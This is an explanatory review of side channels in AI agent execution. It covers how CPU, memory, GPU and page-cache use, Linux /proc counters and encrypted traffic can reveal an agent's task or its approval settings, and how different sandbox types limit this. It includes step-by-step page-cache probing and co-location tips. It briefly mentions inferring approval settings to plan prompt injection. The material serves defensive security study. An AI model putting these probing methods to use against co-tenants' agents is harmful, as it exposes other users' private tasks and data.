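# Resource-consumption side channels in AI agent execution: what CPU, memory and GPU use reveals, and how isolation limits it

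## What is a resource-consumption side channel, and where can an agent have one?

A resource-consumption side channel is a way to infer something about a program's private data from how much processor time, memory, storage or graphics-processor (GPU) time the program uses, and when. The observer measures this use without reading the program's files or messages. An AI agent is a language model working in a loop. The model picks an action, such as running a test suite or reading a file, other software carries it out, and the model receives the result and picks the next action. Agents often run on computers that many customers share at the same time, and different private tasks can use different amounts of those computers' resources.

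### Origins

Researchers first studied this kind of leak on ordinary software. Operating systems record figures for every running program, such as its memory size and how often it has had the processor, and Linux by default let any user read many of these figures for other users' programs. In 2009 Zhang and Wang, in *Peeping Tom in the Neighborhood*, used one such figure, the position of a program's stack in memory, to detect another user's keystrokes. Three years later Jana and Shmatikov, in *Memento*, showed that memory use can also reveal which web page someone is visiting. Their attacking program, which ran under a different user account with no special rights, did little more than repeatedly read how much memory a web browser occupied. Loading a page makes the browser allocate memory for scripts, images and layout, so the sequence of sizes varies from page to page. When they tested the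 front pages of the 100,000 most popular websites, between 30% and 50%, depending on the browser, produced a pattern distinctive enough to recognise. Counters of processor scheduling also revealed when a user pressed keys, usually to within a few milliseconds.

Cloud customers who rent virtual machines can't read each other's accounts this way because each has their own operating system, but they do share hardware. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009) found that in some scenarios a few dollars bought a 40% chance of placing a virtual machine on the same physical server as a chosen target in Amazon's EC2 service. They could then time their own memory accesses, which slowed as web traffic to the neighbouring virtual machine rose.

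The same team also built covert channels, in which two cooperating programs deliberately use a side effect to pass data. In the simplest design, the sender sits idle to transmit a 0 and accesses memory intensively to transmit a 1, while the receiver times its own accesses. Their best version on EC2 carried about 0.2 bits per second. An unoptimised version that used the hard disk carried 0.0005 bits per second, or roughly one bit every half hour. A side channel has no cooperating sender, so a working covert channel proves only that the hardware can carry a signal. Ristenpart and colleagues take it as evidence that an exploitable side channel may exist, which seems about right. Covert channels also matter in their own right wherever a sandbox is supposed to stop code from communicating.

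### One task and the machines beneath it

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a private repository. The agent's control program, often called the harness, combines the request with its standing instructions in a prompt and sends it to a model server. The server returns text or a request for a tool call, a step in which the agent runs a program or service. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a typical coding agent handles a tool call. The control program parses the tool request, starts a new process inside a sandbox (the isolated environment in which the tools run), collects the output and returns it to the model. This repeats until the model's reply contains no tool request. The control program, tools, sandbox and model server together make up the agent runtime.

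The model server usually handles requests from many customers, who share its GPUs and sometimes its stored results. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains that serving systems store intermediate results for the opening of a prompt, so they don't have to recompute them when the same opening appears again. If customers share these results, a fast response can reveal that someone has already sent the same text.

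The control program may run beside the tools or separately from them. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's hosted service began with the control program, the sandbox and the session log in one container. Anthropic later moved the control program and the log out because a failed container took the whole session with it, start-up was slow, and code written by the model ran beside the user's credentials. Side channels were not among the stated reasons, but the move affects them. If the parts run on separate machines, a neighbour of the sandbox shares hardware with the tool calls but not with the control program or the log. The log needs some care wherever it is stored because, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, it holds every model call, tool call and result.

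In a hosted service, the sandbox often shares a physical machine with co-tenants, meaning other customers' workloads. Operators have a strong reason to pack sandboxes tightly, because a sandbox is mostly idle while the model computes its next step. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sandboxes that each need one processor every other second and could take turns on a single one. The system it describes promises customers more resources than the host physically has, and achieved 3.8 to 10 times the throughput of fixed reservations. Tight packing causes contention, the slowdown one program suffers because another is using the same hardware. Without careful scheduling, a job that asked for ten cores may get only six when several sandboxes become busy together. Li and colleagues are concerned that this corrupts the measurements of agents that tune software for speed.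 A co-tenant can also use the slowdown to infer what the other sandboxes are doing.

Their design also shows how much the operator routinely sees. Software on the host records each sandbox's processor use, memory traffic and tool activity, and a proxy between the agent and the model sends the names of the requested tools to the scheduler. The scheduler needs all this to decide which tool call may start.

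Neighbouring sandboxes may compete for the disk that holds their repositories and installed programs. If they also share an operating-system kernel, they can share its page cache, the memory in which the system keeps recently read file contents. When two sandboxes start from the same installed image, a file that one has just read may load faster for the other.

### Three kinds of sandbox, one set of hardware

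The kernel is the core of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time, and programs send it requests called system calls. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) sorts sandbox products by whose kernel the code inside them uses.

- A container's programs use the host's own kernel, which keeps them apart by giving each container a restricted view of files and processes. Inside the Daytona product, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found a kernel version string identical to the host's.
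- A userspace kernel, such as gVisor, is an ordinary program that answers the sandbox's system calls in place of the host kernel. It makes its own, narrower set of requests to the host.
- A microVM is a small virtual machine with a kernel of its own. Firecracker, which runs the sandboxes of the product E2B, is one program that creates them.

Customers can't always tell from a product's name which kind of isolation they get. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on sandboxing coding agents on Macs, lists Daytona among hosted services that use microVMs, but the default self-installed version that Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested runs containers. Their comparison covers how well a sandbox protects its host from the code inside. It leaves out attacks between customers and hardware side channels, so a good ranking is not evidence that a sandbox protects against either.

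The three kinds look most alike in hardware. A processor cache is a small, fast memory on the chip that holds copies of recently used data. The largest one, the last-level cache, usually serves many cores. When one program fills it, that program's data pushes out other programs' data and their next reads take longer, so a program can gauge its neighbours' activity by timing its own reads. Giving each sandbox a separate kernel does not by itself change this, because the kernels still run on the same chip.

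### From secret to guess

A leak runs along a chain. The secret $S$, say which of two test suites the repository contains, influences the agent's activity $A$, here the programs it runs. The activity produces a resource trace $R$, a record over time of how much of a resource the workload used. An observer obtains some coarse or noisy version $O$ of that trace and turns it into a guess $G$:

$$S \to A \to R \to O \to G$$

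Each arrow means that the next item depends only on the one before it and on randomness unrelated to the secret. Under that assumption,

$$I(S;G) \le I(S;O) \le I(S;R) \le I(S;A),$$

where $I(S;X)$, the mutual information, is the average number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $S$. This is the data processing inequality. The reason is easiest to see in the extreme case. If both test suites produce the same distribution of traces, nothing anyone computes from a trace can tell them apart, because the trace was the only route back to the secret. A better classifier makes fuller use of $O$, but it can't put back what the measurement lost.

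Attackers usually know something beforehand, such as which model the agent uses. *On Conditional α-Information and its Application to Side-Channel Analysis* (2021) analyzes the corresponding problem for cryptographic keys. In that setting, the attacker knows the text being processed, every link of the chain holds given that text, and the amount of leaked information limits the attacker's success rate. The chain must also include everything the observer sees. If someone measures both memory use and network traffic, $O$ has to include both, because each can reveal the agent's activity.

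Fu and colleagues use the inequality to interpret one of their experiments. They recorded which parts of a model ran during an agent's work, then replayed a fixed summary of that recording on other hardware and measured the replay. The replay could not contain more information about the secret than the recording did, so recovering the secret from the replay showed that the recording contained it. They needed a separate attack to test whether a neighbour could get the secret on a live server.

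The average number of bits leaked is a poor guide to harm, though. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) illustrate this in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* with an example, worked out here for an 80-bit key. One leak discloses the entire key one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. Another always discloses eleven bits. The second looks slightly worse by mutual information, at 11 bits against about 10.2. Yet the first lets an attacker guess the whole key with a probability of at least 1/8, compared with $2^{-69}$ for the second. They instead propose *maximal leakage*, the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation can multiply the chance of guessing the secret or anything that depends on it. A leak of one bit at most doubles that chance. The measure obeys the same inequality along the chain, and it is zero only when the observation and the secret are independent.

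In practice a leak needs three conditions. Jana and Shmatikov state two of them outright: resource use must depend on the secret, and someone must be able to observe the use. Their recognition method supplies the third, that the observer can decode the observation. For this the patterns have to be stable, meaning similar each time the same page loads, and diverse, meaning different for different pages. Their browser experiments include a failure of each condition:

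- **Dependence.** Chrome's networking process reused the same buffers for whatever passed through it, so its memory size said nothing useful about the individual objects on a page.
- **Observation.** A browser written in Java managed its memory internally. The operating system saw too little of the changes, and the attack did not work.
- **Decoding.** The American and German Google front pages came from one template and looked nearly alike, while the BBC's page carried changing advertisements and didn't even resemble itself from visit to visit.

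Agents may be harder to decode than browsers in that last respect because, as Zheng and colleagues observed, an agent can take different steps each time it attempts the same task.

### What could leak, and to whom

The most obvious secret is the agent's task, meaning whose repository it is working on or what kind of problem it has to solve. The user's files are another, and even the existence of an item can be sensitive. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes how a query's delay can reveal whether a record exists. The choice and order of tools can reveal a company's internal procedures. Prompt text can also be sensitive, since it includes the user's messages and the operator's standing instructions, which many operators keep confidential.

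Approval settings, a less familiar target, determine whether an agent must ask a person before a consequential action, such as deleting files or sending data out. The secret can be as small as one bit, but Fu and colleagues explain that it helps an attacker plan prompt injection, which hides instructions in content the agent will read. An attacker who knows which agents act without asking can choose which ones to target. Recovering the setting does not reveal the prompt's wording, and the attacker in their study already knew the two candidate settings.

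What an observer can learn depends on where it sits.

| Observer | What it shares with the agent | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| A process on the same computer | Kernel, processor, memory, disk, perhaps a GPU | Figures the operating system publishes about other programs; its own slowdown |
| A co-tenant | The physical machine; also the kernel, if the sandboxes are containers | Its own slowdown; with containers, any machine-wide figures the kernel exposes |
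| Another user of the model server | The server's GPUs and queue, perhaps its stored prompt work | How long its own requests take |
| The cloud operator | Control of the host | Resource use of each sandbox, continuously; on an ordinary machine, memory contents too |

The first row covers agents on a personal computer. According to *SideKernel*, the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini rely on operating-system isolation, so the agent's tools run on the same kernel as the user's other programs. The operating system's rules then determine whether those programs can read figures on the tools' resource use.

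A co-tenant on a GPU and a customer of the model server may use the same chip, but they measure different things. The attacker in the *PolicySniff* study ran a separate process on the agent's GPU and timed its own small computations. It sent no requests to the agent's service and shared no cached prompt computations with it. A customer has only the service's public interface, which is much easier to get access to but lets them observe less.

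Researchers differ on whether to treat the operator as an attacker. Ristenpart and colleagues trusted the cloud provider and studied only attacks by other customers. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, include a malicious or compromised operator. They note that whoever controls the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can read the user's context in plain text, so such an operator doesn't need a side channel. A side channel becomes useful to the operator when the agent runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts against the operator, because the operator still schedules the machine and measures its resource use.

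## Does an agent's CPU and memory use depend on private data?

An agent's memory use depends heavily on which commands it runs, and those depend in part on the user's private request and files. It is much less certain that a particular task leaves a recognisable pattern. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who wanted to fit more agents onto each machine. They did not test an attack, but measured their own sandboxes with full access to the operating system's counters and to logs of the agent's actions. Their results therefore show how an agent's activity affects its resource use, which another user of the same machine would see less precisely.

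### A steady base and short bursts

Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 111 problems from SWE-rebench, a benchmark built from issues in public code repositories. The agent attempted all of them with GLM-4.7-Flash, a model running on a local GPU, and 33 of them also with Claude Haiku 4.5, which it reached through a cloud service, for a total of 144 runs. Each run had its own container with no resource limits. The researchers recorded the container's CPU and memory use once a second and logged the type and time of every tool call.

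In the traces, memory use averaged about 185 MB early in a run, when little but the agent's own software was loaded. When a tool call started a heavy command, memory use typically rose to between 500 MB and 2 GB, then fell back. These bursts lasted one or two seconds. In the most abrupt case, memory use changed by 2.9 GB within a one-second interval.

To see whether tools were responsible, Zheng and colleagues counted the readings above 300 MB. In the Haiku runs 98.5% of these memory bursts fell within tool calls, although tool calls took up only 28.5% of the time. In the GLM runs the share was 67.3%, in 35.8% of the time. An observer would care more about how much likelier a burst is during a tool call than at other times, which follows from the same figures. For Haiku's memory it is

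$$\frac{98.5/28.5}{1.5/71.5} \approx 165.$$

| Trace | Time in tool calls | Bursts in tool calls | Burst rate in tool calls, relative to other times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, memory | 28.5% | 98.5% | 165 times |
| GLM, memory | 35.8% | 67.3% | 3.7 times |
| Haiku, processor | 28.5% | 55.3% | 3.1 times |
| GLM, processor | 35.8% | 30.2% | 0.8 times |

A memory burst almost always meant that a tool was running with Haiku, but it was only a weak sign with GLM. Processor bursts with GLM were slightly less common during tool calls than outside them. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the local model keeping the processor busy between calls, but elsewhere they write that tools account for almost all the processor load when inference is local. They don't explain the memory bursts that occurred outside tool calls with GLM. Some may be due to leftover memory, since repeated test runs did not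 always release what they had used.

### Which command is running?

Claude Code runs most programs through one tool, Bash, which passes a command line to the operating system. Bash accounted for 98.8% of all tool time in the GLM runs, so the tool's name is almost no help in predicting the resources a call will use. The command matters far more. Zheng and colleagues found that peak memory differed 13.7-fold between Bash calls, depending on what they ran.

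Among the common command categories, test runs raised memory use the most, by 518 MB with Haiku and 234 MB with GLM at the 95th percentile. Package installation reached about 233 MB at the same percentile. Git operations averaged 13.5 MB and file exploration averaged 4.5 MB. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference because they compare 95th percentiles for the heavy commands with averages for the light ones.

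Running times differ even more. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) compared ten agent frameworks, the software that turns a model's replies into actions, on the same 11 SWE-rebench problems. The median call to pip, Python's package installer, took 4,212 milliseconds, compared with 40.7 for Python and 2.9 for a text search with grep. Sampling memory once a second would miss most of the Python and grep calls.

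Hong's memory figures are much smaller than those of Zheng and colleagues. In the CAMEL framework, for example, the median pip call added only about 3.2 MB. Both results can be right, because a median is barely affected by the rare large installations that set a 95th percentile. Still, a typical installation may be hard to spot from memory alone. A command's run time could also partly reveal whether it succeeded. Failed pip calls lasted about three seconds, compared with four for successful ones, and failed searches ended early.

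The agent framework also affects the pattern of resource use. MetaGPT launched about 117 programs for each tool call, while CAMEL launched three. A median Python call lasted about 30 milliseconds under MetaGPT and 333 milliseconds under LangGraph. An observer who had learned to recognize commands under one framework could not simply apply that knowledge to another.

An observer trying to recognise tools would want a catalogue of their costs, and one now exists. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *PeakBench*, built it to test whether agents can schedule several tools at once without overloading a machine. It covers about 1,200 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface for connecting tools to models. For each tool they could profile, the researchers had a model write three different valid inputs. They ran the tool on each input and recorded its duration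 and its processor, memory, GPU, network and disk use, distinguishing a cold start from a run with the tool already loaded. They describe the total cost of tool $v$ on input $x$ as

$$r_{\text{total}}(v,x) = r_{\text{static}}(v) + r_{\text{dynamic}}(v,x).$$

The static part, such as the memory that holds a loaded model's weights, depends only on the tool. The dynamic part also depends on the input, so the contents of a private file could affect this part of the trace.

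Chen and colleagues observe that tools with similar functions can differ greatly in resource use, which would help an observer tell them apart. But unrelated tools can also have similar resource use. The catalogue labels 632 tools memory-heavy and 436 lightweight, and its six resource-use labels allow at most 64 combinations, far too few to single out one tool in 1,200. The underlying measurements are finer than the labels, but three inputs per tool are too few to establish whether resource use varies more between tools than between inputs to the same tool. Chen and colleagues did not try to identify tools from their resource use.

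CPU and memory use can vary more widely in agents that do other kinds of work than in coding agents. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten applications, including web browsing, office work and automated research, and found sandboxes using up to 28 GB of memory in one session. In a simple system that retrieves documents before the model answers, they also found that changing only the input could move the slowest step between encoding text and searching the database. This is better evidence that resource use depends on data than a comparison of commands can give, but it is far from showing that the data can be recovered.

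### What could someone conclude from one trace?

The most extreme trace that Zheng and colleagues recorded came from an issue in pydicom, a library for medical-image files. Memory use stayed near 230 MB for most of the run, but at one point it rose to 4,060 MB and fell back within seconds. The average was 264 MB. On an issue in streamlink, a tool for network streaming, the same agent software peaked at 291 MB.

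To an observer with only the pydicom trace, the flat stretches and the burst would suggest that the agent mostly waited for its model and then ran something resource-intensive. The burst is far too large for a typical Git operation or file listing. An observer who knew something about coding agents might guess that the agent was running tests, which took up most of the Bash time in the Haiku runs and the largest share in the GLM runs.

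The observer couldn't identify pydicom from the trace, because an issue in numba, another scientific-computing package, also needed much more memory than the command-line and network tools did, and many repositories outside the benchmark could too. The observer also couldn't work out what the pydicom issue was, what code the agent wrote or whose medical images the tests loaded. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB across all the tasks, but a single peak gives only limited information about a task.

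A short list of candidates makes the observer's job much easier. If the repository must be either pydicom or streamlink, Bayes' rule gives the odds after seeing a trace $O$:

$$\frac{P(\text{pydicom}\mid O)}{P(\text{streamlink}\mid O)} = \frac{P(O\mid \text{pydicom})}{P(O\mid \text{streamlink})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{pydicom})}{P(\text{streamlink})}.$$

Suppose an agent working on pydicom runs the memory-intensive command in a fraction $q$ of its attempts, and an agent working on streamlink never runs anything like it. A 4 GB burst then shows that the agent is working on pydicom, while the absence of a burst multiplies the odds of pydicom by $1-q$. If the odds start even, the absence of a burst lowers them to one to ten when $q$ is 0.9, but only to one to two when $q$ is 0.5. How much the trace reveals therefore depends on how consistently the agent runs the command. The published data aren't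 enough to estimate $q$, because the main dataset has only one run for each combination of task and model.

The order of bursts may add information that the peak lacks. In 28 of the 33 Haiku runs and 108 of the 111 GLM runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. One GLM run had 56 consecutive retries. A long series of similar bursts could indicate an agent stuck on a failing test, though Zheng and colleagues did not check whether anyone could recognise this from the trace.

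An operator may not need to separate the bursts, because a resource controller can record each command separately. The one that Zheng and colleagues propose puts every Bash command in its own accounting group and records the command's duration and peak memory. It also lets the agent declare beforehand whether it expects to need a lot of memory. This is sensible for sharing a machine, but the resulting records are much easier for the operator to interpret than a continuous trace.

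### The same task, run again

Jana and Shmatikov's method relied on stable patterns, which agents may not produce. Zheng and colleagues ran an agent three times on the same issue in the data-versioning tool dvc, and the runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds. The agent's solution also differed each time in its strategy, code changes and number of files.

Such variation in running time is a serious problem for matching a trace against a stored example, but three runs of one task are too few to support a general conclusion. Zheng and colleagues report running times for these runs but not peak memory. All three could have included the same resource-intensive test command at different moments, in which case a method that ignored timing might still have recognised them. There is some reason to expect peak memory to vary less than running time. Across the whole dataset, the number of exchanges with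 the model correlated with running time (0.57 to 0.82) but hardly at all with peak memory (below 0.11), so an agent that deliberates for longer doesn't necessarily run programs that use more memory.

Hong's comparison is stronger counter-evidence. Hong split the variance in each measurement into parts explained by the framework, by the task, and by neither. The framework explained 52.95% of the variance in peak memory, while the task explained only 4.22%.

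An observer who already knows the framework can ignore the variation it causes, so the last column below gives the task's share of the rest of the variation. For processor time and programs launched, the task's share is the total minus Hong's other two figures.

| Measurement | Framework | Task | Remainder | Task's share once the framework is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory | 53% | 4% | 43% | 9% |
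| Processor time | 23% | 8% | 69% | 10% |
| Programs launched | 31% | 6% | 63% | 9% |
| Running time | 25% | 20% | 55% | 27% |

Based on these figures, peak memory is a good indicator of the framework but not of the task. Running time is the most informative about the task, so an observer may need to see only when the sandbox becomes active and when it stops, without access to memory counters.

Differences between the two studies may explain the twenty-fold range of peaks across tasks that Zheng and colleagues reported. They used a single framework and ten times as many tasks, including a few with extreme demands. They also ran each task only once per model, so their range mixes differences between tasks with differences between runs. Hong's method identifies tasks that are heavy or light across all frameworks. If a task is heavy only under SWE-agent, that effect goes into the remainder,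 although an observer who had studied SWE-agent could use it. The 9% therefore probably understates what a well-prepared observer could learn, and it describes only a single peak, not the whole trace. Measuring how recognisable a task is would take many repeated runs of the same tasks under the same framework, which neither dataset contains.

Start-up happens before the agent makes any choices, so its duration could narrow down the project however unpredictably the agent behaves afterwards. In the runs by Zheng and colleagues, starting the container and the agent took between 31% and 48% of the total time. Preparing the container image, the bundle of files from which a sandbox starts, took most of that time, and larger images took longer. The images ranged from 2.9 to 17.3 GB, but most were between 3 and 4 GB, so only the unusual ones would stand out. A service that started every customer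 from the same image would avoid the problem.

### Recognising an agent's skills by radio

The closest thing to a direct test of recognition comes from *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a defence designed to detect when an attacker has hijacked an agent, even if the attacker controls the operating system and can falsify its logs. Processors and memory give off weak radio waves that change with their activity. The researchers placed receivers about 2 cm from a laptop and trained a classifier to recognise the agent's "skills", which are steps lasting several seconds each, such as analysing a database or compressing log files.

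With three skills to choose from, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a skill's recordings that the classifier finds with the share of its identifications that are correct. With 16 skills, the score fell to 0.146, compared with about 0.06 for random guessing among equally common skills. When Gan and colleagues tested the skills in pairs, the score exceeded 0.80 for only 12 of the 120 pairs. The classifier scored above 0.94 when telling the most distinctive skill, which builds and releases software, from several others. Skills that use the hardware in similar ways were hard to tell apart.

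Much of the difficulty came from changing conditions. On average, the radio features carried about 18 times as much information about the round of data collection as about the skill running. Gan and colleagues therefore tested the classifier on rounds excluded from its training, which is a much fairer test than shuffling all the recordings together.

Detecting attacks, which requires fewer distinctions, was more successful. On 11,800 recordings, the system caught every attack and raised false alarms on 1.16% of normal activity. However, the signal at one of the radio frequencies partly reflected the processor's adjustments to its own clock speed. When tested with frequencies chosen by measurement and the 14 attack types left after filtering, the system caught 90.3% of attack recordings and correctly recognised 70.0% of background recordings. Performance on other devices and other days remains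 limited without recalibration.

A co-tenant in a data centre can't put a receiver next to the machine. The receivers took 20 million samples a second, so they captured far more detail than a co-tenant would get by reading memory use once a second. But memory counters can be specific to one sandbox and don't drift with temperature. Gan and colleagues also located the active part of each recording using the agent's own event records, which an outside observer wouldn't have. The results support only the conclusion that a few skills with very different demands can be recognised from hardware activity, and that this quickly becomes difficult as the list of skills grows.

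### From the agent's activity to the user

Recognising what an agent does matters more if it also reveals something about the user. Studies of network traffic have drawn this further inference. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) considers an eavesdropper who sees encrypted traffic between a user and various specialised agents. Encryption hides the content but not the size and timing of the packets. From these, the paper's classifier distinguished five kinds of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and identified which of 50 agents was in use with an F1 score of 0.866.

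The eavesdropper then combines these identifications over time to infer the user's occupation. Someone who often uses a diagnostic agent may be a doctor, and someone who uses several coding agents is probably a software developer. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and had the system predict the three most likely groups for each user. Random guessing would include the correct group 25% of the time. The system's predictions included it 73.9% of the time for 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are most relevant, and 58.9% of the time when the simulation covered all 923 occupations in the O*NET database. For 49 real participants, using their preferences among agents, the figure was 69.1%.

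The simulated result may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same occupational data to create the users and to link agents with occupations. The test on real participants is a useful check, though there were few of them.

In principle, an observer could make the same inference from memory or processor use, because the last step needs only a list of the agents or activities, however it was obtained. But the result depends heavily on the quality of that list. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy in inferring occupations rose almost in proportion to accuracy in identifying agents. Identifying a general-purpose coding agent also reveals less about the user than identifying a specialised medical one, so the observer would have to rely on the coding agent's commands, such as repeated use of medical-imaging software.

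*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that encrypted traffic between a group of cooperating agents and their model can also identify the group's task, even when the observer captures only some of the connections. The structure of the work is enough to identify the task, so padding every packet to the same size would not hide it. Resource traces may reveal the task too, because they also show the alternation between waiting for a model and running tools. *ANT* (2026) offers a benchmark for finer distinctions in network traffic, down to 47 groups of elementary actions.

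### Has anyone carried out such an attack?

Seven literature searches in late 2026, six of preprints and one of the wider web, found no published attack that recovers an agent's task from its processor or memory trace, though the searches were not exhaustive. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (November 2026), a paper on what agents' web activity reveals, reviews earlier privacy attacks on agents. The side-channel attacks it covers rely on the sites an agent visits or its encrypted traffic, not its processor or memory use.

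*Detokenization Leaks* (2026) describes a program that recovers text generated by a language model on the same computer. The program monitors the processor cache while the model's software converts its numerical output into words. Where this works, it can reveal far more than the name of a task, but the leak comes from individual memory accesses rather than total memory use.

The *MICRO25 GateBleed Presentation* (2026) concerns the matrix-arithmetic unit in some processors, which responds more slowly after it has powered down. The presentation lists places in two agent libraries where this delay could depend on the type of action the agent has chosen or the state of its planner. The delay would then reveal a single decision inside the agent, not its whole task.

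In the closest attack on an agent itself, Fu and colleagues inferred an approval setting from GPU time. The attack worked only if the attacker had already profiled the exact task.

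## What do the operating system and shared storage show a neighbour?

Zheng and colleagues could record an agent's memory use in detail because they administered the machine. A neighbouring sandbox has two weaker sources, the resource figures that the operating system lets any program read and the speed of storage it shares with other sandboxes. In a container, some of the operating system's figures describe the whole machine, including other customers' work. Shared storage can carry a signal even between virtual machines.

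### What Linux reports, and about whom

Linux reports resource use through special files that exist only in memory. When a program reads one, the kernel fills in the current figures. Files under `/proc` cover running programs and the state of the machine, while files under `/sys` mostly describe its hardware. The kernel can also measure and limit a set of programs together as a control group, which has its own files. Most container systems put each container in a separate group. Newer kernels also provide pressure statistics, which give the share of recent time in which programs were waiting for the processor, memory or disk.

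A container restricts only some of these files. It hides other containers' processes, for example, but the kernel keeps a single set of disk statistics, and every container that can open the file sees the same numbers. Without further masking by the product, the division is roughly this:

| Files | What they report | What they cover in an ordinary container |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered folders in `/proc` | Memory and processor time of one program | The reader's own sandbox |
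| Control-group files | Memory, processor time and pressure of one group | The reader's own sandbox |
| `/proc/meminfo`, `/proc/stat`, `/proc/loadavg` | Free memory, total processor time, number of programs ready to run | The whole machine |
| `/proc/interrupts`, `/proc/diskstats` | Signals from hardware devices, reads and writes on each disk | The whole machine |
| `/proc/pressure` | Time lost to waiting | The whole machine |
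| Hardware descriptions in `/sys` | Models and serial numbers | The whole machine |

A microVM's kernel produces its own versions of these files, which describe the virtual machine. gVisor also generates its own.

Machine-wide figures mix everyone's activity together. If $C(t)$ is the total memory in use at time $t$ and $x_i(t)$ is the part used by sandbox $i$, an observer in sandbox $j$ can subtract its own share:

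$$C(t) - x_j(t) = \sum_{i \neq j} x_i(t).$$

If only one other sandbox on the machine is busy, the result is close to that sandbox's own trace, and the burst to 4 GB that Zheng and colleagues recorded would probably stand out. When thirty sandboxes are busy, their bursts overlap, and a neighbour cannot tell from the total which sandbox caused which burst.

*On Security Measures for Containerized Applications Imaged with Docker* (2020) summarises work by Luo and colleagues, who listed changes in memory use and the amount of space used on a shared disk among the possible channels between containers. Disk use could help reveal which packages an agent installs, since installing the same package takes up about the same space each time, but that is a guess from the mechanism, not an experimental result.

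### Twenty-eight probes in five sandboxes

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested how much of this information reaches code inside five sandbox products. They read 28 items in each product's default sandbox, compared them with the same items on the host, and counted a leak when the sandbox returned the host's value. All 140 checks ran on one server within 401 milliseconds.

| Product | Kind of sandbox | Leaks | Host information that came through |
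|---|---|---|---|
| e2b | MicroVM | 0 | None |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 0 | None |
| arrakis | MicroVM | 1 | Processor model |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 2 | Total memory, product name of the machine |
| Daytona | Container | 10 | All three of the above, kernel version, processor microcode version, disk models, disk serial numbers, list of partitions, interrupts, disk statistics |

The leaks have different causes. The processor model leaks in arrakis because of a default setting that the operator can change. gVisor exposes two of the host's values because its developers have not yet replaced them with artificial ones. Daytona's leaks come mostly from sharing the host's kernel, but Daytona also runs its containers in a privileged mode that turns off several of Docker's usual protections, so a more tightly configured container might reveal less.

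Ten of the 13 leaks are facts, such as the processor model or total memory, that stay the same whatever the neighbours do. They can still help an attacker prepare. For example, a customer who finds the same disk serial number in two of their own sandboxes knows that both are on one machine, which is useful when trying to place a sandbox on the same machine as a particular target.

Only Daytona exposed counters that change with activity. The interrupt file counts how often each device has interrupted the processor, and the disk statistics count reads and writes. The partition list doesn't count activity, but it can change when the host attaches or removes a disk. In an earlier run, a leftover network disk appeared in the host's list but not in the container's, so the comparison found no leak there.

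Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that all five products hid the host's load average and uptime. The load average measures how many programs have recently been running or waiting to run, so hiding it removes an obvious clue to how busy the neighbours are. This result is surprising for Daytona, because Linux does not normally give a container its own load average. Both values also change constantly, so a container could return the host's true uptime and still not match a snapshot taken a moment earlier. Raising the load on the host while watching the load average inside the container would show whether the host's figure is really hidden.

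The 28 probes did not include free memory, total processor time or the pressure statistics, which are probably the most useful figures for watching a neighbour. The study also left out attacks between customers, so it shows what a program inside Daytona can read, but not whether that program could tell a neighbour's test run from a package installation. To find out, someone would have to record the counters while a neighbour performed known tasks and other sandboxes were busy on the same host.

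The Tako VM sandbox's own *Security Analysis* (2026) rates the information available through `/proc` in its ordinary containers as a medium-severity problem and recommends running them under gVisor instead.

### How one sandbox's read speeds up another's

Masking every counter would still leave programs sharing the page cache, where the operating system keeps file contents in memory. The system divides these contents into 4 kB pages and records which file each page came from. When a program reads part of a file that is already in the cache, it gets that copy, whichever program first read it.

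Containers that start from one image have most of their files in common. The image consists of read-only layers, which the host stores once, and each container adds a private layer for its own changes. Suppose one container runs a program from the image. The kernel loads the parts of the program file that it needs, and these pages stay in the cache. A second container can detect this in three steps:

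1. It gets a chosen page out of the cache, for example by using so much memory that the kernel discards older pages.
2. It waits while its neighbour works.
3. It reads the page and times the read. If the read is fast, some program has probably used the page in the meantime.

The difference is easy to measure. Neela, Juffinger and colleagues reported in *Eviction Notice* (February 2026) that reading a page took 0.86 microseconds from memory and 46.66 microseconds from disk. Timing the processor's own caches works similarly but requires much finer measurements.

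The method has limits. The observer's own read puts the page back in the cache, so the observer has to clear it before measuring again. Linux also tends to load up to 32 pages when a program asks for one, which can make an unused page look used. The most important limit for privacy is that the containers share only the image's files. The user's repository and any packages the agent installs go into the private layer, where a neighbour has no copy whose reads it could time. The cache can therefore reveal that somebody ran a common program, but not the private data the program worked on.

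### Page-cache attacks since 2019

The first attack of this kind, described in *Page Cache Attacks* (Gruss, Kraft and colleagues, 2019), didn't need a clock on the local machine. It used `mincore`, a Linux system call that reported which pages of a file were in memory to any program with permission to read the file. Each query took about two microseconds, but clearing the page between queries took much longer and limited the attack to 6.7 measurements a second. The flaw is listed as CVE-2019-5489 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the Linux developers restricted `mincore` so that it gives useful answers only to programs allowed to change the file.

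After this repair, another system call still revealed the same information, as *Layered Binary Templating* (2022) explains. Linux 6.5 then introduced `cachestat`, a faster call for the same purpose, which again revealed it for files the program could read but not write. Neela and colleagues reported the problem (CVE-2025-21691), and the developers fixed it in February 2025.

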